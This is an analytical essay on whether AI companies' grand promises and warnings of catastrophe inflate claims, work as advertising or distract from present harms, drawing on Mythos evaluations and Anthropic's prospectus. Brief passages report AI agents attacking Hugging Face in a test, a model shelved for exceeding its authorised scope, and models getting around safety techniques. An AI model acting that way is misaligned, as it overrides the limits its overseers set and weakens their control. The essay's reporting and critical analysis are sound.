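Benefits on this scale can make almost any harm look acceptable. Altman wrote in "The Intelligence Age", in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, that "the upside is so tremendous" that people owe it to themselves to work out how to handle the risks. In the later essay he expects "whole classes of jobs going away", but also expects the world to get richer so quickly that it can afford new policies. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in his 2023 manifesto, arguing that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths.

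This reasoning is weak because nobody can check the size of the outcome it relies on. Suppose a project will certainly reduce society's welfare by 50 units and has a 1 per cent chance of increasing it by 10,000. Its expected benefit is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so it looks worthwhile. If critics then show that the loss is really 500, a promoter can make the project look worthwhile again by raising the possible benefit to 100,000. A campaigner can justify any restriction in the same way by imagining a big enough disaster. Large stakes are a reason to examine the probability more closely, and the promoter or campaigner usually supplies that figure too.

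### The Manhattan Project comparison

In July 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Altman compared its development to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Windows Central quoted him describing scientists who look at their creation and ask, "What have we done?" He also complained that there were "no adults in the room" to oversee AI. TechRadar's *OpenAI's CEO says he's scared of GPT-5* called this "somewhat disingenuous" coming from the man in charge of the product.

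By mid-August Altman was dealing with a troubled launch. Some users wanted OpenAI's older models back, and he paraphrased their complaint as "You took away my friend", according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). He also said that scientists were finding they could do real research with GPT-5, and demand from developers had doubled within 48 hours. GPT-5 was a successful product that annoyed the public, but its consequences were nothing like those of the bombing of Hiroshima. Altman could answer that he was comparing how the builders felt, not what the product could destroy. The comparison still presented an ordinary release as a major event in world history before anybody outside the company could test it.

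The Manhattan Project's scientists had a definite goal, and they learned whether they had reached it when they tested a bomb in July 1945. No such test exists for AGI, which also weakens the analogy between the two projects.

### How promises get money and staff

Sociologists of technology were studying large promises long before ChatGPT, in a field called the sociology of expectations. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when its practical value is unproven but investors must keep funding it. Their example was clinical biotechnology, including gene therapy. Nerlich (2017) explains that scholars in the field call expectations "performative" because when people describe a future convincingly, others invest in it or start work on it, which helps bring it about.

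In 2010 Hassabis and his colleagues at DeepMind told investors that they would first "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. People were confused, he recalls, and the company raised only a couple of million dollars. For months its program could not win a single point at Pong, the simplest of the Atari games, and the money was running out. Then the program began to win. DeepMind went on to build AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and then AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If the investors had waited for proof that the plan would work, DeepMind might have achieved none of this. But the example is subject to survivorship bias, since people whose equally grand plans failed in 2010 are not invited to Stanford to talk about them.

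Van Lente (1993) mainly argues in *Promising technology* that promises also turn into requirements, even for people who never made them. Once enough people believe that a technology is coming, a company or country that ignores it seems negligent. One of his cases was the worldwide race for high-definition television. The same has happened with AI. The White House's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) called for a national effort in AI "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Altman had made the same comparison on a podcast four months earlier, although the officials may not have got it from him.

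The money can make the promise come true by paying for chips and researchers. Altman describes this as a "flywheel", in which the economic value of AI pays for more data centres to run more powerful AI. The money can also let a company hide a failure by improving its products, moving its deadline and presenting the improvement as progress towards the original goal. Outsiders may be unable to tell real progress from hidden failure for years.

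Critics often point to the timing of the 2024 essays. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI was raising $6 billion to $6.5 billion when "The Intelligence Age" appeared. ITPro noted that Anthropic was looking for funding when Amodei published his essay, but said this could be a coincidence. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, because companies that spend so much on computing are nearly always raising money.

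Frightening promises can spread in the same way as hopeful ones. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) asked why pessimistic stories about AI had done so well and looked for the answer in competition for media attention. Criti-hype helps spread an inflated promise by presenting it as a threat.

### The case against AGI

The sociology of expectations does not show that any particular promise is false. Several critics argue that the promise of AGI is.

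In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal of AGI to a family of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They link these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, which also hoped to produce a superior kind of being. This may explain why some founders find AGI so attractive, but ugly origins don't make a goal unachievable. Their engineering argument is stronger. Engineers test a product against a description of what it should do, and a system meant to do everything has no such description, so nobody can show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres prefer systems built for defined tasks.

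The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, called the mythology of AGI "the argument to end all arguments" in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. A government that worries about a data centre's electricity use or a chatbot's errors is told that these matter little compared with a machine that will cure cancer and fix the climate. *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025) makes a similar charge in its title. Whether AGI is an illusion and whether it distracts regulators are separate questions. Officials can be wrong to put off ordinary regulation while they wait for AGI even if it is possible, and some of them may have regulated perfectly well even if it is an illusion.

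The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case against the short deadline in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people can stay in control of AI and that its effects will take decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They argue that inventing AI methods, building useful applications and adopting those applications each proceed at their own pace.

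Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of the same delay in AI. One survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate when its developer tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The developer had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which a hospital would not know in time.

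They also expect the goal of AGI to keep receding. If AGI means a machine that can do all economically valuable work, the goal shifts each time AI takes over a task, because that task becomes cheap, people move on to other work, and the list of valuable tasks changes. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

Slow adoption may well delay the benefits of AI without delaying every danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think that both benefits and risks come mainly from the deployment of AI, so faster progress in the laboratory matters less than it seems. But OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them.

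### Does the language mislead the public?

Some critics blame the industry's vocabulary. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' words into questions, and was astonished when people credited it with empathy. Rehak cites this example and argues that words such as "decide" and "autonomous" still draw attention away from the companies that design and use the systems. If he is right, describing machines as thinking should make people overestimate AI.

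Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, a study of language that attributes human abilities or traits to something that isn't human. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems such as Netflix's. Half of each group read articles that described AI in human terms, in which, for example, nobody fully understands how models "think", while the other half read versions in which nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

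The wording made little or no difference to the 13 opinions the researchers measured, including views on who is to blame when AI does harm, whether it will replace doctors and whether people might lose control of it. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the opinions and was unclear on the other.

The remaining 97 of the 815 participants read unedited articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as clearly worse, and they lost some confidence in safety testing. Surprisingly, the evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI. The researchers only compared these readers' answers before and after reading, so some may have guessed what change the study was looking for.

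The result counts against the idea that a few human-sounding verbs quickly mislead readers. It is much weaker evidence about claims of historic importance, because the researchers changed the verbs but not the praise. Both versions of one passage mention the "runaway success" of deep learning models. Hou and colleagues also note that small effects might build up over years of exposure, and that they did not study other countries or a representative sample of Americans. The participants also weren't deciding whether to invest in an AI company or how to regulate one. Still, if content matters more than wording, critics would do better to check whether a claim is true than to object to its verbs.

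### What happened to the large claims

In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Rehak quotes as an early critic of hype, mocked the daily reports that computers could play chess, translate languages and recognise patterns, and would "soon be able to take over our jobs". Computers now do the first three very well. The people Dreyfus mocked were wrong about the date by decades, which would have mattered to anyone investing in 1972, but not about what computers could eventually do.

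Some recent claims came true much faster. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch introduced that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

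Between the two scores, Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of the whole FrontierMath collection, corrected the problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But the corrections can explain only a little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, the best score in 2025 would have been only about 9 per cent of the sound problems (5 ÷ 0.58). Predictions in 2025 that AI would soon master such problems were therefore correct, even though they sounded like sales talk.

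Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a skill is to score, the less it resembles professional work. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but this shows little about whether it could practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge and much of a lawyer's work calls for judgement. Likewise, solving a problem that a mathematician has already solved and can mark is only part of doing mathematics.

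A model's test score can also depend on its harness, the software that feeds it information and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The best models scored about 0.5 per cent in March 2026. In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation treated the lower score as the fair comparison with other models and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

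Both numbers are real. A customer who uses OpenAI's own tools may care more about the higher one, and even the lower one is an enormous advance in six months. The inflation came from announcing the higher number as though the model had achieved it alone.

Amodei's best-known forecast was roughly right for his own company but wrong for most others, an easy mistake to make from inside an AI laboratory. Early in 2025 he said that within six to nine months AI would be writing up to 90 per cent of software code. By January 2026 this was largely true at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), but at most other businesses the share was 20 to 40 per cent. Anthropic later put its own figure for May 2026 at over 80 per cent. Still, the share elsewhere had been close to zero three years before. That is a fast rise for a technology expected to take decades to spread, though writing code is an unusually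 easy first use for AI.

The largest promises, about health and prosperity, are the least fulfilled so far. AlphaFold is the best exception. Researchers had worked out about 150,000 protein structures in 50 years, and DeepMind used AlphaFold to predict some 200 million and released them for free. Hassabis says three million researchers now use it. But AlphaFold is a specialised scientific tool, so its success is only indirect support for promises about AGI. In August 2026 Amodei said that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Fortune (2026) reported that he saw "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine and vowed to make no empty promises until there was more to show.

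### How to recognise an inflated claim

To judge whether a claim is inflated, it is more useful to look at what the speaker has committed to than at the size of the claim. In July 2025, a prediction that AI would solve a fifth of the Tier 4 problems by September 2026 would have sounded modest, and it would have been far too low.

To make a large claim accurately, a speaker should give a result that could fail to appear and a date for it. Amodei's forecast about code included both, so people can say that he was wrong about most companies, but Pichai's comparison of AI with fire included neither. Somebody else should choose the test conditions, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with its standard harness, and the speaker should report the less flattering result along with the better one.

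Evidence has to match the claim, so a high score in mathematics supports only a claim about mathematics. To show that AI makes lawyers or doctors better at their jobs, Narayanan and Kapoor would build the application and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. When they wrote, such studies had generally found real but modest benefits. A company that claims historic importance for itself, and not just for AI, would also have to show what would have gone worse without it.

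Amodei's biggest forecast could pass most of these tests if he made it slightly more exact. If biology has produced about one major discovery a year, a tenfold increase would mean about ten a year, and biologists could agree now on what counts as a major discovery. But his period of 5 to 10 years starts only when powerful AI arrives, so if the discoveries fail to appear, he can say that powerful AI has not arrived yet.

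## Do warnings of danger work as advertising?

Warnings of danger might bring in money and staff, as promises of cures and abundance can. In 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark that "doomsaying is great marketing". He argued that people who believe AI could end human existence will also think work on AI is important, and will worry about being left behind if they don't use it. Calo knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were genuinely afraid.

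This is the sales-pitch argument, the claim that warnings of danger advertise the power of the product. It has three premises:

1. A warning of catastrophe implies that the technology is powerful.
2. Customers, investors and possible recruits want power and will pay or work for it.
3. The company gains more from this than the warning costs it in frightened customers, legal liability and stricter regulation.

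If all three are true, warnings benefit the companies that issue them. Many critics add that companies issue the warnings for this reason. That claim about motive needs separate evidence that executives would warn less if they gained nothing by it. People who had no AI to sell, such as Turing and Hawking, gave similar warnings, so someone can believe AI is dangerous without having a commercial incentive, though this doesn't show what motivates any particular executive.

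Warnings could also attract investment without anyone planning it. If half the founders of AI companies sincerely feared the technology and investors happened to prefer them, these founders would run most of the surviving companies after a few years, even though none of them had raised an alarm for money.

The argument came back in 2026, when the BBC ran an article headed "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them" and the columnist Parmy Olson called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. Serazio allows that a warning can be true and still sell, and considers the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", which leaves the motive open. If a true and sincere warning would sell just as well as a cynical one, nobody can tell the two apart by their effect on sales.

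### Which dangers make a product attractive

A warning that a product is dangerous does not always imply that it is powerful. A car that catches fire is dangerous because somebody built it badly, and the danger doesn't make anyone want it more. Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some emails, but something can be that destructive and still be useless for office work, as a hydrogen bomb is.

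A warning is much more likely to work as advertising when the harmful ability is also the useful one. In January 2026 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. An employer can read that as a forecast of a smaller wage bill. Olson doubts the forecast, citing among other things a survey of 6,000 executives in the US and Europe, in which 90 per cent of businesses had seen no effect of AI on employment in three years. The warning could therefore be effective advertising even though there is little evidence so far that the forecast is right.

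Warnings about loss of control are less attractive to customers. A company that wants software to process invoices doesn't want a model that might resist being switched off. An investor who looks further ahead may still take such a warning as a sign that the technology will soon be extremely capable. So the sales-pitch argument is more plausible for investors than for ordinary customers.

Serazio studied more than 70 commercials for AI and reports themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. He also calls AI "deeply unpopular", and in Hou and colleagues' experiment, people who read articles about catastrophic dangers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society afterwards. These findings suggest that warnings of danger are an unlikely way to sell AI to the public.

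Olson suggests that warnings could also work as advertising by making the speaker more believable. Studies going back to the 1940s show that people are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case, particularly to educated or sceptical audiences. When Altman told a US Senate hearing that AI could "go quite wrong", he may have made everything else he said more believable. This benefit goes to the company that gives the warning. A warning that only makes AI in general look powerful helps every AI company, including those that kept quiet, so a purely commercial company would rather let its rivals give it.

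The cynical explanation that companies issue warnings to look honest can explain almost anything. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's training, failures and safety problems, may be advertising. Companies published them voluntarily, and OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model but left out the prompts and interventions of the people involved. That omission is a good reason to distrust the story. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also gave examples of the model's shortcomings compared with the company's own researchers and engineers. A critic can say that the alarming story makes the model look powerful and that the shortcomings make the company look honest. If both count as advertising, no system card could be evidence against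 the theory.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a fairly convincing continuation of a given text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published only a small version at first and larger ones over the following months. In November it released the full model and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

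Olson writes that "nothing happened" after the release, except that people grew more curious about what OpenAI was building. If she is right, OpenAI overestimated the danger, though its caution may still have been reasonable because nobody knew beforehand what people would do with the model. OpenAI had no commercial text model to sell in 2019, so any advertising benefit had to come through its reputation with investors and researchers.

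The false alarm also hurt the credibility of OpenAI and other companies. Seven years later, Olson cited GPT-2 as a reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's warning about Mythos. Each alarm over a model that turns out to be harmless makes the next one less believable, so warnings may stop working as advertising even if they work at first.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, including Apple and Amazon. The model had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, which criminals could have used to shut systems down or take them over. Anthropic's partners were to secure important software first, in a programme called Project Glasswing, for which the company offered up to $100 million in credits for its models. It also released what Olson called a "slick video". Olson conceded that, without any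 insight into the model, it was hard to judge how much of the warning was scaremongering.

Some outsiders did have access to Mythos Preview. The best-known early test is the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute, a British government body, had built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which it estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking puzzles, a kind that no model could complete before April 2025.

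The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies once inside their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial systems. A newer version later completed both, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

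Some security experts doubted that Mythos was as exceptional as Anthropic made it sound. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects their objections. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools his project had already used. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented. Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of tests, and that no disaster followed its launch.

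Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. It estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the previous trend at building exploits, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some of the tests in which the two models performed equally well had used an early, weaker version of Mythos.

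The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. In April, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record at 21 organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 per cent above. But companies were suddenly spending far more on searching for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. Epoch AI concludes that the abilities of Mythos "aren't just 'hype'".

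Anthropic's warning held up much better than OpenAI's had in 2019. It was right about exploits but may have overstated Mythos's ability to find flaws. Anthropic could still have had a commercial reason for restricting Mythos, and the doubts about finding flaws make this more plausible. If other models could find the same flaws, keeping Mythos from the public protected people less, while Anthropic still benefited from the impression that nobody else had anything like it.

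Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic began selling a version to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and costs twice as much as the company's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Critics can point to the long preview and the premium price as signs of marketing. But Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on better safeguards, and Fable 5 redirects risky requests about cyberattacks and biology to a weaker model. It also redirects some legitimate scientific and security work, which makes the product worse for paying customers. Either sincere caution or shrewd marketing could explain the way Anthropic released the model.

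### When holding back is evidence of sincerity

An AI business can thrive without frightening anyone. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, Mistral (a French developer) has not made a habit of such warnings, and Nvidia grew rich under a chief executive who dismisses them. Warnings could still earn Anthropic money even though other companies do without them, because companies in different positions need different advertising. Meta and Mistral built much of their reputation on models that anyone can download, so they would hurt themselves by saying that such models are too dangerous to release. They can also profit from the impression of power that Anthropic and OpenAI create.

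Defenders of the companies can instead point to actions that lose the companies money. An act is a costly signal if an insincere person would be unlikely to accept the losses it brings. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A company that only wanted publicity would be unlikely to hold back a new flagship, because doing so loses sales and gives rivals time to catch up.

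How much this proves depends on what a company unconcerned with safety would have done in the same position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring in $500 million but its misbehaviour would probably cost $450 million in refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. A company that shelved it would give up only $50 million. If the expected damage were $600 million, even a company unconcerned with safety would shelve it.

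Commercial caution could explain much of the decision, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its authority and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier. The loss may also have been temporary, since thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was already expecting version 6.2. The decision is still evidence that OpenAI saw a real problem with the model, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a profitable release for safety.

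Even a real sacrifice can be advertising, because advertising normally costs money. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, safety is central to Anthropic's brand, and investors should watch whether stronger safeguards slow its releases or limit what it earns from its best models. A delay that loses sales this year might bring in cautious corporate customers next year. A sacrifice is therefore strong evidence of sincerity only if it is larger than any plausible return.

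Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may meet that standard. The company refused to give the US government permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated it a national security risk. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company has told investors that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts as a result. A company that cared only about sales would probably have given way. But Anthropic was defending limits on how the government uses AI, so the dispute is weak evidence of whether its leaders fear extinction.

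### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic made public its prospectus, the document that describes the company to potential shareholders. Warnings of catastrophe are most likely to work as advertising on these readers. The State of AI, a little-known news site, argues that Anthropic had unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk until then, and that doing so had helped it stand out from its rivals. The site contrasts this with a prospectus, which investors can hold a company to.

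Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people at the company share this concern. It also said that its models do a growing share of its safety research, that they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

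The length of a risk section is poor evidence of alarm, though. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares Anthropic's 69,800 words of risk factors with Meta's 15,600, but the second-longest section, at 50,400 words, is from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and isn't widely seen as a threat to humanity. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks. They have good reason to, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger the company disclosed. The law therefore gives companies an incentive to include remote dangers as well as to describe them accurately, and The State of AI's argument accounts only for the incentive to be accurate.

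The wording is more informative. thezvi read it closely and found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary technical ones, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He thinks it played down the danger "quite a lot", but Mills calls these some of the most extreme risk factors in history. Both descriptions are fair, because the warnings are extreme for a share offering but mild for a company whose chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Anthropic missed its best opportunity to attract investors with warnings of doom, if it thought they had that effect.

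The founders' letter in the prospectus is closer to what the critics describe. "Anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good," the founders wrote, before presenting Anthropic as a company founded largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. They treated the danger as a consequence of AI's power, but they told investors about that power directly and did not need the danger to suggest it.

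A warning of extinction might do little to deter a company's investors. If Anthropic killed everyone, thezvi remarks, its shares and its bonds would perform identically. Every other investment would too, so fear of extinction gives nobody a financial reason to prefer a different company. An investor can take the warning as information about how powerful the technology is and ignore the rest. Smaller disasters are worse for the share price because shareholders would survive to bear the losses.

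### What investors and recruits did

The New Republic calls Amodei's January 2026 essay "a pitch deck" and points out that 17 days after he published it, Anthropic raised $30 billion. Negotiations over such a sum had probably begun before the essay appeared. The timing of Amodei's hopeful 2024 essay was just as convenient, so if the timing shows that fear attracts money, it also shows that hope does.

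The share offering provides better numbers, but it does not make it any clearer whether warnings of danger work as advertising. In early October investors were talking about a value of $2 trillion. Anthropic set a range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November and then sold at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The shares closed their first day just above $97, 17 per cent above the offer price, while US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

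Anthropic's valuation does not show whether its warnings attracted or deterred investors, because they were learning a great deal else about the company. People who think warnings sell can cite the price above the range and the first-day rise, while those who think they hurt can cite the half a trillion dollars lost from the expected value since October. Revenue for the third quarter was $16.96 billion, 47 per cent more than in the second, and the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases. thezvi links a fall of about 4 per cent, as measured by prediction markets, to disappointment that revenue had not grown even faster. Share prices respond to new information, and Anthropic's warnings were already familiar by October 2026.

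On the first day of trading, Amodei repeated that people might lose control of AI and promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that new systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors evidently stayed, but they may have liked the business enough to tolerate the message.

The State of AI reports that Coxon joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. If the company's warnings helped to attract him, they attracted someone who took the danger seriously enough to resign within months and publicly accuse the industry. His case shows a drawback of recruiting this way that the sales-pitch argument usually leaves out, though a single case can't show whether such recruits are common.

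### How to measure the effect

None of these observations isolates the effect of a warning, because something else always changed at the same time. To isolate it, researchers could run an experiment with people who choose software for their companies. All of them would see the same accurate test results for an unnamed model, and a random half would also read a statement that the model is exceptionally powerful. Within each half, a third would read a warning that criminals might misuse the model, a third would read one that people might lose control of its successors, and a third would read no warning. All participants would then say how much they would pay for the model, how much they trust its maker and whether the government should restrict it.

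A company that wants to look powerful can boast, so critics who call warnings a sales pitch have to explain why it would frighten people instead. Suppose that buyers would pay $100 a month if they read neither a boast nor a warning, $120 after a warning alone, $125 after a boast alone and $110 after both. The warning would work as advertising compared with silence, since it adds $20, but boasting would add $25. The warning would also take $15 off the price if buyers already knew from the boast that the model was powerful. A company with these customers would do best to boast and keep quiet about the danger. If buyers distrusted the boast and believed the warning, the warning could be the better advertisement, and the critics would have a much better case.

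A company could run the same test on recruits by varying its job advertisements at random and counting the good applicants each version attracts. For investors, researchers could compare Anthropic's share price just before and just after an unexpected warning, subtracting the change in other AI shares over the same hours. They would need warnings that arrive without other news. Amodei's essay of 30 November would be a poor choice because he also announced in it that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, and either the warning or the delay could have moved the price.

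## Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction argument is the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal Nature published an editorial entitled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors wrote that talk of AI destroying humanity "plays into the tech companies' agenda" and hinders regulation of the harm AI is already doing.

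*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) identifies two complaints in the editorial. The first is that stories about all-powerful machines encourage countries to race to build them, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that the stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules.

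Neither complaint quite explains how one worry displaces another. In the magazine Noema that July, the AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors suggested that this happens because people and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. They were mainly concerned that climate change, nuclear war and pandemics would be neglected, but biased hiring software could be neglected for the same reason.

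Critics who call warnings of extinction a distraction also assume that the danger is small. If it is large, people who fear extinction could equally complain that concern about deepfakes distracts from it. Evidence about what people pay attention to can show whether one worry displaces another, but not which deserves the attention.

Some AI executives also make the distraction argument. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, contrasted "doomsday scenarios" with immediate and tangible risks. Both companies were building large models, and rules meant to prevent catastrophe would apply mainly to such models. An argument used to criticise AI companies can therefore also help them justify themselves.

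### The comparison with tobacco

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, argues that AI companies shift attention from the harm their products do now to the catastrophe they might cause one day. He considers this radically different from what the tobacco industry did. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met in New York, worried that the government might act on the evidence that smoking was harmful, and decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly. He also points out that even the nuclear industry, which had real catastrophes to worry about, always played them down.

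Kayser-Bril argues that the warnings of 2023 helped AI companies in two ways. They made the problems politicians were then discussing (discrimination, deepfakes and the pollution of information) look small next to the end of civilisation. They also suggested that only the people who made such powerful systems could control them. He doubts that the executives agreed on this story at a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well it worked and kept telling it.

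That plausibly explains how a story could spread without a conspiracy, but the comparison with tobacco also shows a problem with the explanation. Cigarette companies that asked for more research gave politicians a reason to wait, whereas an AI company that warns of extinction gives them a reason to act, and they might act on present harms at the same time. The strategy works only if politicians concentrate on the future danger or leave the companies to deal with it themselves.

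AI companies haven't given up the older strategy either. Kayser-Bril reports that in a March 2026 trial, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. Google owns both YouTube and DeepMind, whose head signed the extinction statement, so the same company can warn of a future catastrophe while asking for more evidence about a present harm.

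### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the distraction argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts, because academics had rarely examined it in detail. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy and argue for regulating themselves.
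3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
4. Political leaders focus their proposed laws on future AI.

Another premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for this than warnings of extinction, since it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. But in at least one case, a warning may have encouraged someone to build AI. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) report in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that Altman has said Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the longest-standing advocates of slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. They suggest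 that people may simplify "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. This supports *Nature*'s complaint about a race more than the claim that warnings draw attention away from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues address the dominance of executives by arguing that the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy debates, usually while playing down the risks. They conclude that executives owe their prominence to money and power, not to talk of extinction. This argument is incomplete, because talk of extinction can add to the power executives already have. Ministers who would have consulted a chief executive anyway may listen for longer if they believe that executive is one of the few people who understand a mortal danger.

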